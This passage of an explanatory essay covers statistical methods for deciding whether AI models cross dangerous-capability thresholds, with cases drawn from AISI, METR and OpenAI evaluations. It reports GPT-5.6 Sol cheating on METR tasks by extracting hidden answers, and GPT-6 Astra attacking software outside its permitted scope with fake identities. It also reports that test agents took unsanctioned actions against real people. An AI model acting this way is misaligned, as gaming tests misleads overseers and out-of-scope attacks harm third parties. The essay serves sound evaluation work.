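A policy could require restrictions only when the lower bound exceeds the line, which puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to restrict the model. The developer in the example could then release the model. But a model with a real success rate of 20%, twice the line, would succeed in six or fewer runs, and so go unrestricted, in 61% of such tests. The lower bound is particularly uninformative when successes are rare. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that it is often zero, because raising it above zero can take an enormous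 number of samples.

The alternative is to clear a model only when the upper bound is below the line, which requires the developer to show that the model is safe. Under this rule, a model at or over the line has at most a 5% chance of being cleared. *AgentAssay* (2026) proves the equivalent result for software agents that must reach a minimum success rate. However, the rule also holds back some safe models. A model with a real rate of 2% would complete at least one of 30 runs, and so not be cleared, 45% of the time.

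Clearing a model this way still shows only that it met the limit the policy set in advance. *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026), a protocol for evaluating AI systems, includes a check that found no errors in 20 components. The upper bound on the error rate was 13.9%, so the check passed under the preset tolerance of 20%. The same result would have failed with a tolerance of 10%.

The burden of proof also affects how much a developer wants to test. If someone else has to prove that a model is dangerous, the developer benefits from running fewer tests, because a few runs rarely prove anything. If the developer has to prove that the model is safe, it needs at least 29 runs to clear the 10% line, however well they go. This is a strong reason to put the burden on the developer, who controls the model and usually pays for the testing. How strict the proof should be is a separate question that depends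 on the costs.

### Deriving the standard from the costs

Let q be the probability that the model is over the line. If the developer releases it, the expected cost is q × C_miss, where C_miss is the cost of releasing a dangerous model. If the developer restricts it, the expected cost is (1 − q) × C_false, where C_false is the cost of restricting a safe one. Restricting is cheaper when

q > C_false / (C_false + C_miss)

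*Misclassification cost-sensitive ensemble learning* (2020) credits this standard machine learning rule to Elkan. It is Kaur's release rule written as a probability instead of odds. If a miss is 19 times as bad as a false alarm, the developer should restrict the model whenever q is above 1/20, or 5%. If the two were equally bad, the threshold would be 50%.

The 5% in this rule applies to q, the probability that this particular model is dangerous given its test result, whereas the 5% in the exact bound limits how often a procedure goes wrong when a model is dangerous. To calculate q, the developer needs a prior, meaning how likely each success rate seemed before the test.

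The simplest prior treats every rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely. After 2 completions in 30 runs, it gives a 39% probability that the real rate is above 10%. If a miss is 19 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold for restricting the model is 5%, so the developer should restrict it, at least for now. The probability is 4.2% after 29 runs with no completions and 4.5% after 2 completions in 61 runs. With this prior and ratio, weighing misses against false alarms therefore gives almost the same answers as the 95% upper bound. A policy writer can justify the usual 95% by saying that a miss is about 19 times as bad as a false alarm, and critics can then argue about that ratio.

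However, treating all rates as equally likely means assuming, before any testing, a 90% chance that the model is over the line. If similar models have mostly scored around 5%, the developer might use a prior that averages 5% and carries as much weight as 20 runs. The probability that the model is over the line then falls to 12%, which is still too high to release it. A prior that averages 1% and carries as much weight as 100 runs reduces the probability to about 1 in 7,000, and the developer would release the model. The test result is the same in all three cases, but in the last one the prior outweighs it.

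Bowyer and colleagues use the equal-weight prior for this reason. They acknowledge that an informative prior can give tighter intervals, but the knowledge behind it is usually missing or unreliable, and a bad choice biases the answer. Ignoring earlier evidence altogether also wastes information. If last year's model completed the task in 8% of runs and the new one is better at everything else, starting from an estimate of 1% would be odd. A reasonable compromise is to fix the prior before the test and limit its weight to a small fraction of the planned runs. The policy could also allow a prior to make clearance harder but never easier.

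*To do or not to do* (2021) points out that the cost rule requires calibrated probabilities, meaning that about 5% of the models given a 5% chance of being dangerous should turn out to be dangerous. Nobody knows of enough dangerous models to check this. The rule also treats every miss as equally bad, although a model that succeeds in 60% of attacks would do much more damage than one that succeeds in 11%.

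### Thirty runs can be worth fewer than thirty

The exact bound assumes that runs are independent, meaning that once the overall rate is known, the result of one run doesn't help predict the next. Test questions often come in groups that break this assumption. If a reading test has ten questions about one difficult passage, a model that misunderstands the passage may get all ten wrong. Miller found that accounting for such groups on one reading test tripled the standard error, which made the test only as precise as one with about a ninth as many independent questions.

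Survey statisticians measure the loss of information with the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of tasks from each source and ρ is the correlation between results on tasks from the same source. ρ is 0 if the results are unrelated and 1 if they are always the same. Dividing the total number of tasks by the design effect gives the number of independent tasks that would be equally informative.

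Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, tested the formula on real results. One benchmark in the study makes many variants of each school mathematics problem from a template. The standard deviation of the score across draws of 100 problems was 2.7 percentage points when the problems came from 100 templates and 9.2 points when they came from only 10. The 95% confidence intervals that ignored the templates contained the true score about half the time. With ρ at roughly 0.74, the formula gives a design effect of 7.7, so 100 problems from 10 templates were worth about 13 independent ones.

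The loss isn't always this large. In a benchmark of software tasks from 12 code repositories, ρ was only about 0.04, and Qiu estimated that 40 tasks from two repositories gave as much information as about 26 drawn at random. A developer can't tell whether the loss will be large or small without looking at data.

The same problem affects repeated runs of a single task. Miller explains that asking a model the same question many times averages out the randomness in its answers, but not the luck of choosing that question. In the example, all 30 runs used one simulated network. If testers reset the network each time, the runs are independent and the bounds of 1.2% and 19.5% are valid for that network. But the gang attacks seven different companies, and this network might be unusually easy or hard to take over.

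Suppose the developer builds six networks and runs the model five times on each, with a correlation of 0.3 between runs on the same network. The design effect is 2.2, so the 30 runs provide about as much information as 14 independent runs. Even with no completions, the upper bound would be roughly 20%, and the developer would need about 64 runs without a completion instead of 29. Running the model once on each of 29 networks would achieve the same with fewer runs, but building 29 realistic networks is a lot of work.

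Results from only one network can't show how much results vary between networks, whatever calculation is used. In the repository benchmark, Qiu tried a common correction that estimates the variation between sources from the evaluated tasks. When all 40 tasks came from one repository, the corrected intervals never contained the true score. Qiu then estimated ρ beforehand from separate data and widened the ordinary intervals to match, which brought their coverage back to 94% or 95%. For the network test, this would mean trying earlier models on several networks and using those results to set the margin for the new model.

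### The UK network-attack range

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) runs a real test much like the one in the example. Taking over its simulated corporate network, "The Last Ones", requires 32 steps, starting with reconnaissance, and AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* (April 2026) reports that Anthropic's Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the whole attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer checkpoint (a later saved version of the same model) succeeded in 6 of 10. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 succeeded in 3 of 10.

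AISI didn't publish a trigger line for this test. The table shows what the results would imply under the example's 10% line and under a much looser 50% line.

| Completions | One-sided 95% bounds | With a 10% line | With a 50% line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 10 | 8.7% to 60.7% | Unresolved | Unresolved |
| 6 of 10 | 30.4% to 85.0% | Over the line | Unresolved |

A score of 30% is three times the 10% line, but its lower bound falls just below the line. A policy that restricts only proven dangers would therefore let the developer release the earlier checkpoint, though one more completion would have put the lower bound above the line. The cost rule supports restriction much more clearly. The probability that the model is over the line is 98% if every rate was equally likely beforehand, and 67% with the prior that averages 5%. Either figure justifies restricting the model even if a false alarm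 is as bad as a miss.

Ten runs also could never have cleared a model against a 10% line, because even ten failures in a row would leave an upper bound of 26% on its success rate. A test this short can still reveal that a model is dangerous.

The rise from 3 completions to 6 is weak evidence that the newer checkpoint is better, because a gap at least that large in the same direction would occur 18% of the time if the two were equally capable. The newer checkpoint also completed a second range in 3 of 10 attempts, which supports a real improvement because no model had completed that range before. Measuring partial progress also helps to compare models. The earlier checkpoint completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps on "The Last Ones", compared with 16 for the next best model, and a count of full takeovers would not show that difference.

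These bounds cover only chance variation on this network. AISI had just two ranges when it published the results, and neither had active defenders, which makes the attacks easier than many real ones. But AISI also expected scores to keep rising if the model could use more computing power than the test allowed.

### The novice biology trial

In the second case, people use a model, which makes each run far more expensive. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to work through tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus. Half of them, chosen at random, could use the internet and the leading AI models of mid-2025, with the developers' safety filters off. The other half could use only the internet.

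The main measure was whether participants completed three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with AI models completed all three (5.2%), as did 5 of the 76 without (6.6%). The ratio of the two success rates was 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The models might therefore have cut the success rate to about a quarter of what it would otherwise have been, or raised it to more than two and a half times that level.

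After seeing the data, Hong and colleagues added a Bayesian analysis that combined the results of all five laboratory tasks. They estimated that AI models raised the success rate on a typical task of this kind by a factor of 1.42, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62 and an 85.5% probability that the models helped at all.

Suppose a policy restricts any model that at least doubles novices' chance of success. The interval from 0.74 to 2.62 includes 2, so the developer couldn't clear its models if it had to show they were safe, and a regulator couldn't restrict them if it had to show they were dangerous. If the threshold were a threefold increase, both intervals would fall below it and the models would pass. For the rule that weighs misses against false alarms, a bell curve fitted to the logarithm of the success ratio gives about a 14% chance that the models at least doubled success. Under that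 rule, the developer would restrict the models if a miss were more than about six times as bad as a false alarm. For biological weapons, most people would probably consider a miss much worse than that.

The trial's main result was "no significant difference". *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) warns against reading such a result as evidence of safety in studies of harmful assistance, where missing a real effect is worse than a false alarm. It recommends testing whether the effect lies within limits set in advance, and recruiting enough people to have a 95% chance of detecting the smallest effect that matters. Hong and colleagues planned for a 90% chance, but they expected 18.8% of the internet-only group to finish. Because so few did, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. A 95% chance of detecting a doubling of the success rate from 6.6% would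 require roughly 440 people in each group. No developer will put nearly 900 novices through eight weeks of laboratory work before every release.

Recording partial progress is a way to learn more without recruiting more people. The group with AI models was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. That is weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because the same people went through the steps in order, and anyone who got an early start would tend to be ahead at many of them. In a statistical model of how far people got in each task, the probability that AI helped ranged from 81% to 96%.

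Neither analysis allows for better models or more skilled users. Forty percent of the participants with AI access never uploaded an image to a model, and Hong and colleagues say that their results may not be suitable as a worst-case estimate. The trial's upper bound of 2.62 is correctly calculated for the models it tested, but a policy would be wrong to apply it to a model released in late 2026.

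### When the scoring is uncertain

More runs narrow an interval only for a fixed way of counting successes. METR (2026) ran into this problem when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long humans take to do the tasks that the model completes half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated. In one task it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer, and in another it used its intermediate submissions to learn the contents of a hidden test set.

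| How METR counted cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | None given |

Under a policy with a 50-hour trigger line, the model would be below the line if cheating counts as failure and above it if cheating counts as success. If testers discard the cheating runs, the result would be unresolved. Ten times as many runs would make each of these results more precise, but they would still disagree. Discarding the suspect runs also left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that matter most.

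METR's standard method counts cheating as failure, which would put GPT-5.6 about level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. METR didn't consider any of the three figures robust. It concluded that the model was below OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement, based on the long-term trend and on other benchmark results that OpenAI had supplied. This may well be right, but it is an expert judgement, and nobody can calculate its error rate.

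Whether cheating should count as a success depends on what the trigger line is meant to measure. A stolen answer shouldn't count if the line measures whether a model can do honest software research. But breaking rules is most of the task when a model tries to take over a company's network, so a trick should count there if it would also work on a real network. If both completions in the running example depended on a forgotten password, counting them as failures would change the result from 2 in 30 to 0 in 30 and lower the upper bound from 19.5% to 9.5%, which would clear the model without any new runs.

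## Estimating the worst case

The 19.5% upper bound on the model's completion rate, calculated from 2 completions in 30 runs, applies only to the setting tested, but the policy's limit applies to the worst-case setting. Testers can search for that setting by trying to make the model as dangerous as they can, or they can measure how close the model comes to failing on ordinary inputs and extrapolate to the worst input it will receive after release.

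### What the search may use

Two competent teams could report very different worst cases for the same model if one retrained it and the other only wrote prompts. Before testing begins, a policy therefore has to define what testers may do. For the ransomware gang, it might specify the following.

| What the policy has to settle | Possible answer for the gang |
|---|---|
| Safeguards | Filters off, and a version of the model that doesn't refuse |
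| Further training | None, unless the developer sells it or publishes the weights |
| Tools and starting point | Standard hacking software and control of one laptop |
| Attempts | One day per company, seven companies |
| Budget | $5,000 of computing costs |

Testers switch the safeguards off to measure what the model itself can do. OpenAI gives this reason for AISI's decision to disable the filters on GPT-5.6 Sol in a cyber evaluation. DeepSeek also switches safeguards off when it tests models meant for download. Developers still have to test separately how well the safeguards work.

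Further training matters most when a developer publishes the weights, because anyone can then train the model further. A company that keeps the weights on its own servers controls who trains the model, so its policy can leave out further training unless someone is likely to steal the weights.

Realistic tools can make the test itself dangerous. In the GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation, AISI gave the agents live internet access so that they could download software as a human attacker would. AISI later found that in 10 of 122 runs (8%), an agent had taken unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. The runs covered several models, and Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, so the 8% is not the rate for any one model. A policy that calls for internet access should also specify how testers will contain the model.

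Testers can also get the starting point wrong. In December 2026, AISI published results from Zero Energy, a simulated company network with no planted way in. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), a misconfigured router let the models reach protected internal services without first breaking into the outer computers. This made the test easier than AISI intended, and the next version will have separate starting positions inside and outside the network.

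### OpenAI's study of its own open-weight model

In August 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss, a pair of models whose weights anyone can download. Before the release, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues tried to turn the larger model into the most dangerous version a capable attacker could produce (*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, 2025). They assumed an attacker who had technical expertise, good training infrastructure and at least a million dollars to spend on computing, but who could not build such a model from scratch.

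The team started from a near-final checkpoint and rewarded it for complying with harmful requests until it refused almost none. They then trained it further in either biology or hacking. For biology, they used expert datasets and had the model practise with a web browser. For hacking, they used 264 capture-the-flag challenges, puzzles in which the solver breaks into a system to find a hidden string. They kept the professional-level challenges out of training to use in the final test.

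The retraining made a large difference in biology. On one set of questions about creating biological threats, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the retrained model beat an expert baseline of about 20%. Testing the released model alone would have measured only its refusals. The retrained model still fell short of experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols. On OpenAI's own biology tests, it beat the company's o3 model by one point on one test and trailed it on the others. On four tests from the nonprofit SecureBio, it did about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek's R1 with a browser.

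Retraining barely improved the model's hacking. The original model hadn't refused any of the hacking tasks, so there were no refusals to remove. The browser didn't help much, as the retrained model didn't use it in 74% of attempts. On the simulated networks, every model, including o3, scored zero without hints. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as wasting time on slow commands and stopping too early, which training on a few hundred more hacking puzzles won't fix.

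According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that the larger model had not reached the High level in either field, even after the retraining. OpenAI also asked whether the release would substantially advance what open models can do in biology, and found that another open model already scored at or near the same level on most of the evaluations. Wallace and colleagues say that their results contributed to the decision to release the model, but that OpenAI also considered threat scenarios and available safeguards when deciding its risk level. OpenAI did not publish a score that would have stopped the release.

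The comparison with o3 is reassuring only if OpenAI was right to place o3 below High. In July 2025 the company treated another model, ChatGPT Agent, as High for biology, so a model about as good as o3 may have been close to that threshold. The comparison with other open models was more cautious because Wallace and colleagues didn't retrain the competitors, which made gpt-oss look more dangerous relative to them than it probably was.

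The tests may also have understated the worst case. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training sets were small and their tools simple, and they didn't try restoring the biology documents that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data. They were also testing their own employer's product. But since the weights are public, an outside team with enough money can repeat the experiment and try harder, which is rarely possible with a closed model.

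### GPT-6 Astra with its filters off

On September 28, 2026, AISI published a simulation in which the danger came from the model's own choices. Its testers gave GPT-6 Astra a security task and watched whether it attacked software outside the permitted scope. They were looking for supply-chain attacks, in which an attacker slips malicious code into software that other people will install. They turned off the filters OpenAI uses to block this activity.

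Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra completed an attack in 29.2% of its runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3%, and GPT-5.5 in none. Astra created fake identities to deceive the developers of the target software and used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews. It often asked for permission first and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement, which it sometimes took as approval.

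OpenAI called Astra "better aligned than GPT‑5.6 Sol", its predecessor, citing a simulation of ordinary work. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports that Astra received 34 serious flags across the 54,218 tasks, less than half of Sol's 73. In AISI's simulation, however, Astra attacked more than four times as often as Sol.

Both results can be right, because AISI's setting was very unusual. According to Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain*, testers gave Astra a summary of earlier failed attempts, and it then proposed attacking a target outside the evaluation. After AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed local systems were in scope, Astra completed attacks only occasionally. AISI also warned that Astra might have noticed it was in a simulation, which could have changed its behaviour.

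A developer therefore can't quote 29.2% as the attack rate in real use, but it can't dismiss the result. Suppose that one real task in 10,000 puts the model in a similar position without working filters. A million tasks would then lead to about 29 attacks. A sample of 54,218 tasks would include only about five such situations and would have a 21% chance of containing no completed attacks.

### The best score from twenty settings

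A search can also make a model look more dangerous than it is. Suppose testers run the network test 30 times in each of 20 settings (every combination of five prompts, two sets of tools and two time limits), and the model's real completion rate is 5% in all of them. In any one setting, the model has only about a 6% chance of completing 4 or more runs (at least 13.3%). But the chance that it does so in at least one of the 20 settings is about 71% (1 − 0.94²⁰).

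Testers who compare only the highest score with the 10% line will therefore usually conclude that this model exceeds it, although its real rate is 5% in every setting. The effect grows as they test more settings. With 100 settings, at least one will almost certainly show 4 or more completions.

The simplest remedy is to run the highest-scoring setting again and count only the new runs, because testers chose that setting partly on lucky results in the old ones. If the new runs produce 2 completions in 61, the model clears the 10% line in that setting. Adding the original 4 in 30 would make the total 6 in 91 and leave the result unresolved. The new runs should also use new tasks where possible, because testers tend to adjust their prompts and tools to the tasks they have already seen.

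Luck can also lead testers to confirm the wrong setting. If the model's real rate is 20% in one setting and 5% in the other nineteen, the dangerous setting has the highest score outright only 73% of the time. It is among the five highest about 93% of the time, so confirming five settings is much safer than confirming one, but it takes more runs. A model with a real rate of 5% has an 80% chance of clearing one setting with 200 runs, but only about a 33% chance of clearing five. With 500 runs in each, the chance of clearing all five is about 98%.

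If there is no time for new runs, testers can correct the bounds for the number of settings. To keep the chance of any false alarm across 20 settings below 5%, they allow each setting a 0.25% chance of one (5% divided by 20). They then need 9 completions in 30 runs, instead of 7, to conclude that a model is over the 10% line.

A rule that clears a model only if every setting passes doesn't need this correction, because a dangerous setting still has at most a 5% chance of passing its own test. But safe models will rarely be cleared. Even with 200 runs in each of the 20 settings, a model with a 5% rate in every setting would pass them all only about 1% of the time.

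In the running example, testers chose the setting first and then made the 30 runs, so selection didn't inflate the 2 completions.

### Forecasting from ordinary inputs

A developer may test a model on a few thousand questions and then release it to answer billions. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025), written mostly by Anthropic researchers, tries to predict failures after release from these smaller tests.

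These estimates rely on the fact that a model doesn't always answer a question the same way. It might refuse a harmful request 9,999 times and comply once. Jones and colleagues call the chance of a harmful answer the query's elicitation probability. They estimate it by sampling many answers or, with less computation, by reading the probability that the model assigns to one specific harmful answer. A query that never produced a harmful answer in testing can still have a measurable probability of doing so, which shows how close the model came to failing.

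The forecast uses only the highest of these probabilities. In a test of 1,000 queries, the tenth-highest probability is roughly the level that 1 query in 100 reaches, and the highest is roughly the level that 1 in 1,000 reaches. The developer wants to know the level that 1 query in 100,000 will reach.

To find out, Jones and colleagues convert each probability p into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises. They then draw on extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record highs such as floods. It suggests that for many distributions, the share S of queries scoring above ψ follows nearly a straight line at the top of the range, once plotted as a logarithm:

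ln S(ψ) = aψ + b

The method fits the line to the ten highest scores. For a deployment of n queries, setting S to 1/n and solving for the score gives −(ln n + b)/a. Converting this score back to a probability gives the forecast for the worst query.

Suppose the elicitation probability on the line is 10⁻⁶ for the 1-in-100 query and 10⁻⁴ for the 1-in-1,000 query. The exponent shrinks by a third, from −6 to −4, when the number of queries grows tenfold, and the straight line implies that it will shrink by the same proportion with each further factor of ten. The worst query in the test produced a harmful answer only once in 10,000 tries, but the forecast is about 1 in 460 for the worst of 10,000 queries and 1 in 60 for the worst of 100,000.

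The chance of at least one harmful answer can be high even if no single query is very dangerous. With one answer to each query, it is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ). If 100,000 queries each have a 1 in 50,000 chance of a harmful answer, the chance of at least one is 86%. Jones and colleagues also forecast this combined chance, by drawing probabilities from the test results and the fitted line.

In a test on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, the method used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the worst result from 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and it was too low 34% of the time. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores, gave forecasts that were too low 72% of the time.

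The average error was still 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If that average covers the same forecasts as the 72% figure, the forecasts that missed by more than a factor of ten were typically off by a factor of 3,000 or more. Many of the true probabilities were tiny, so a forecast could be off by a large factor and still be close in absolute terms. A release rule that depends on whether a probability is 1 in 1,000 or 1 in a million would need better forecasts than these.

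The forecasts can also guide the search for attack queries. Jones and colleagues used them to decide whether to spend a fixed budget on a cheap model that writes many queries or an expensive one that writes fewer. They chose the better option 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always choosing the option that was better more often.

### When the extrapolation fails

According to *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026), the forecast assumes that the scores will keep following the straight line far beyond the test, and that the test includes the kinds of input that will produce the highest scores after release.

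The second assumption fails when a dangerous kind of input is rare. Suppose that a fraction e of inputs is of this kind, the developer tests m inputs, and users later send N. The chance that the test contains none of these inputs but the deployment contains at least one is

(1 − e)ᵐ [1 − (1 − e)ᴺ]

If e is 1 in 10,000, m is 1,000 and N is 1,000,000, the chance is about 90%. A straight line through the ten highest scores then describes only the common inputs, and even a perfect fit gives no information about the rare kind.

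If 1 in 10,000 inputs is of a rare kind, 30,000 tests have about a 5% chance of missing that kind entirely. But one or two rare inputs aren't enough for a good forecast, and the forecast line can shift widely depending on how many appear. According to Schwarzer and Niekum's analysis, the expected number of rare inputs in the test must be well above ten for the highest scores to come mostly from them. At this rate, that requires several hundred thousand tests.

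Schwarzer and Niekum also tried the method on real user prompts marked as toxic, with a risk score based on the probability that the model's reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one case, chosen to show a large error, they used 250 prompts to predict the highest score among another 2,050, and the forecast was about 60 times too low. An offensive first word is a mild failure, but the result shows that the method can underestimate risk across many models.

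Most of Jones and colleagues' forecasts were nevertheless too high. Schwarzer and Niekum explain that the line-fitting method itself tends to overestimate. Even if the scores follow a perfectly straight line, a forecast from the ten highest scores for a deployment 100 times larger than the test gives, on average, the value to expect from a deployment 460 times larger than the test. A developer shouldn't treat this overestimate as a safety margin, because a rare kind of input or a bend in the line can easily outweigh it.

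They propose retraining the model so that its worst scores fall closer to the line. In two artificial settings, a game in which a language model guards a password and a grid with traps, retraining reduced the squared forecast error by factors of about 60 and 14, respectively. They tested the method only on models of up to 8 billion parameters, and they warn that a model trained to lower its risk score may do so without becoming safer.

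A high forecast is therefore a good reason to start fuller testing, but developers should not rely on a low one to release a model. Testers should also search for rare kinds of dangerous input and then sample within each kind. The worst case is harder to estimate for the network test, because a run takes up to a day and there is no easy way to calculate its chance of success. Testers could score partial progress instead, but they would first have to show that the highest scores follow a line.

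### How much effort should count

A sceptic can object that worst-case testing is rigged because a determined search always finds something, and there is evidence for this. The Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* said in December 2025 that testers could get around the safeguards of every system they had tried. A rule that restricted a model whenever testers succeeded, however much effort it took, would restrict every model without identifying the dangerous ones. Jones and colleagues add that a search can find failures too rare to occur in practice and miss others because it is directed at the wrong place.

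But according to the same government release, the time AISI's testers needed to find a general way around the safety rules rose from minutes to several hours between one generation of models and the next, an increase of roughly 40 times. A trigger rule with a fixed attacker budget can distinguish between those models, even though a determined search succeeds against both.

Sometimes a successful attack costs so little that the budget hardly matters. In the Zero Energy test, GPT-6.2 Astra took over the target part of the network in all 12 runs, which puts the exact lower bound on its success rate at 78%. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Help Net Security puts the median cost of an Astra run at $168, and Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* says the fastest run cost about $50. A criminal could realistically afford $168, so objections to this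 result have to rest on the test conditions, such as the disabled safeguards and the lack of human defenders. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* quotes AISI's warning that a real attacker would also have to get into the network and avoid or outpace any security team.

For a less reliable model, the result can depend on the number of attempts. The gang's $5,000 would pay for 29 runs at $168 each. A model that succeeds in 6.7% of runs would then have an 87% chance of succeeding at least once, compared with 38% if the police catch the gang after seven attacks. The seven-attack limit is right for attacks on live networks, where failures attract attention, but would be wrong for an attacker who can practise in private.

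Wallace and colleagues made the same distinction. They estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 tries per challenge to solve 75% of the professional hacking puzzles. That many might be practical when searching a copy of some software for flaws, but would probably deter an attacker trying to stay unnoticed on a live system.

For some tasks, a model also needs to succeed only once. When OpenAI concluded that GPT-6 Astra had reached its Critical level for cybersecurity, its evidence included exploits that broke out of a web browser and ran commands on the underlying computer. Attackers can reuse a working exploit until someone fixes the flaw, so it hardly matters whether the model succeeds in half its attempts or in one out of fifty.

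For a similar reason, the budget should be larger when the weights are published. A small gang can't spend a million dollars on retraining, but it can download a model that someone richer has retrained and shared. Wallace and colleagues point out that people have already published versions of many open models with the refusals removed. The budget for an open release should therefore match that of the richest attacker who might share the result, so the seven-figure budget assumed in OpenAI's study is reasonable.

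A developer could still abuse this flexibility by choosing a budget just below what its model needs to succeed. The policy should set the budget before testing and justify it based on the threat scenario. It should state the budget in money rather than computing time, because costs fall. A Zero Energy run cost a median of $429 with GPT-6 Astra and $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra, so $5,000 would buy 11 runs with the older model and 29 with the newer one.

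## What to do when the result is unresolved

With 2 completions in 30 runs, neither the developer nor a regulator can show whether the model is above or below the 10% trigger line. More runs would probably resolve this, but they take time. A policy therefore has to specify how the developer will gather the missing evidence and who may use the model until then.

### Two cut-offs instead of one

A policy can use two cut-offs. The developer clears the model if the result is below the lower one and restricts it if the result is above the upper one. If the result falls between them, the developer tests further and keeps the model under provisional restrictions, which end if the later tests clear it. Using the exact bounds, the developer would test further after one to six completions in 30 runs.

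Under the rule that weighs misses against false alarms, the developer would already restrict this model. But that rule compares only releasing and restricting, and here the developer can also pay for more runs.

Anthropic used a staged version of this in its May 2025 policy. In a preliminary assessment, the company checked whether a new model was "notably more capable" than the last one to go through full testing. A model met that standard if automated tests showed a fourfold gain in effective compute, or if six months of improvements in fine-tuning and other elicitation methods had accumulated. If so, the company ran a comprehensive assessment, aiming to finish it and make a decision within about a month. If it still couldn't show that the model was far enough below a capability threshold, it would act as though the model had crossed that threshold.

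Under that policy, a result that stayed unresolved after full testing led to restrictions. Anthropic expected such results and warned of a possibly long period in which it could neither show that models were close to a threshold nor rule out the risk. If a model was just below a threshold, the company could let its training grow by less than the usual factor of four until stronger safeguards were ready.

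### Who may use the model in the meantime

The policy needs a default for the days or weeks of further testing. It could choose among these four.

| Default during testing | If the model is dangerous | If the model is safe |
|---|---|---|
| Release it to everyone | Attackers can use it until the tests finish | Nobody loses anything |
| Release it to vetted customers | Fewer attackers can reach it | Other customers wait |
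| Allow internal use only | It could still cause harm inside the company, or thieves could take the weights | All customers wait |
| Stop most internal use too | Theft of the weights is the main remaining danger | Research waits as well |

If a developer can sell a model to everyone while its test result is unresolved, it has little reason to finish tests that might force it to withdraw the model. Keeping the model restricted until the tests clear it gives the developer a strong reason to finish them quickly.

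How much a delay matters depends on the test. A run of the network test takes up to a day, so a developer with ten copies of the network could finish 45 more runs in five days. At $168 a run, the median for GPT-6.2 Astra on AISI's Zero Energy range, they would cost about $7,600. If every success rate was equally likely before testing, releasing the model without these runs carries a 39% chance that it is dangerous, and few developers could argue that a five-day delay is worse than that risk. Waiting for an eight-week trial with novices is harder to justify, and releasing the model only to vetted customers might be a reasonable compromise in that case.

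Restricting only public release does not address risks inside the company. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) argues that internal use can already pose unacceptable risks from misuse or misalignment, and that even storing a powerful model's weights is risky because someone might steal them. AI Futures Notes' *Beware delaying public deployment* warns against delaying public release unless the developer also delays development and internal deployment. Otherwise a company could spend months using the model to build a stronger one while the public had no access to it. But a complete internal stop would also halt the tests that might clear the model, so any internal restriction needs an exception for testing.

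Provisional restrictions have to be quick to apply. Anthropic's 2025 policy allowed interim measures if they gave the same level of assurance as the full safeguards. Its examples included blocking some responses, switching to a weaker model in the dangerous subject area, and making automated monitoring more sensitive. To protect the weights, the company could move them to an isolated network used for nothing else. If no interim measure was good enough, the company would withdraw the model from use or, if security was the problem, delete the weights.

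### Testing until a pass appears

Suppose the developer instead repeats a short test until the model passes. The test has 15 runs, and the model passes if it never completes the task. A model with a true completion rate of 10% has about a 20% chance of passing. If the developer gives it five rounds and reports only the best one, the chance of at least one pass is about 67% (1 − 0.8⁵). The developer can then publish a passing result even though the model is as dangerous as it was in the first round.

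If a model can be retested until it passes, a stricter test only delays a passing result. With rounds of 29 runs and no failures allowed, a model that fails 10% of runs still has a 21% chance of passing at least one of five rounds.

Adding up all the runs is more honest, but the problem remains if the developer stops at the first favourable total. A developer who checks the exact bound after 29, 46 and 61 runs and stops at the first pass will clear a model whose true rate is 10% in 9% of cases, although each check alone would clear it at most 5% of the time.

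A developer can bias the results toward a pass without meaning to. When a test ends in failure, engineers find a bug, fix it and run the test again, which is sensible, but nobody looks for bugs after a pass. A record of every round, including the abandoned ones, lets a reviewer see how many chances the model had to pass.

### Dividing the allowance for error

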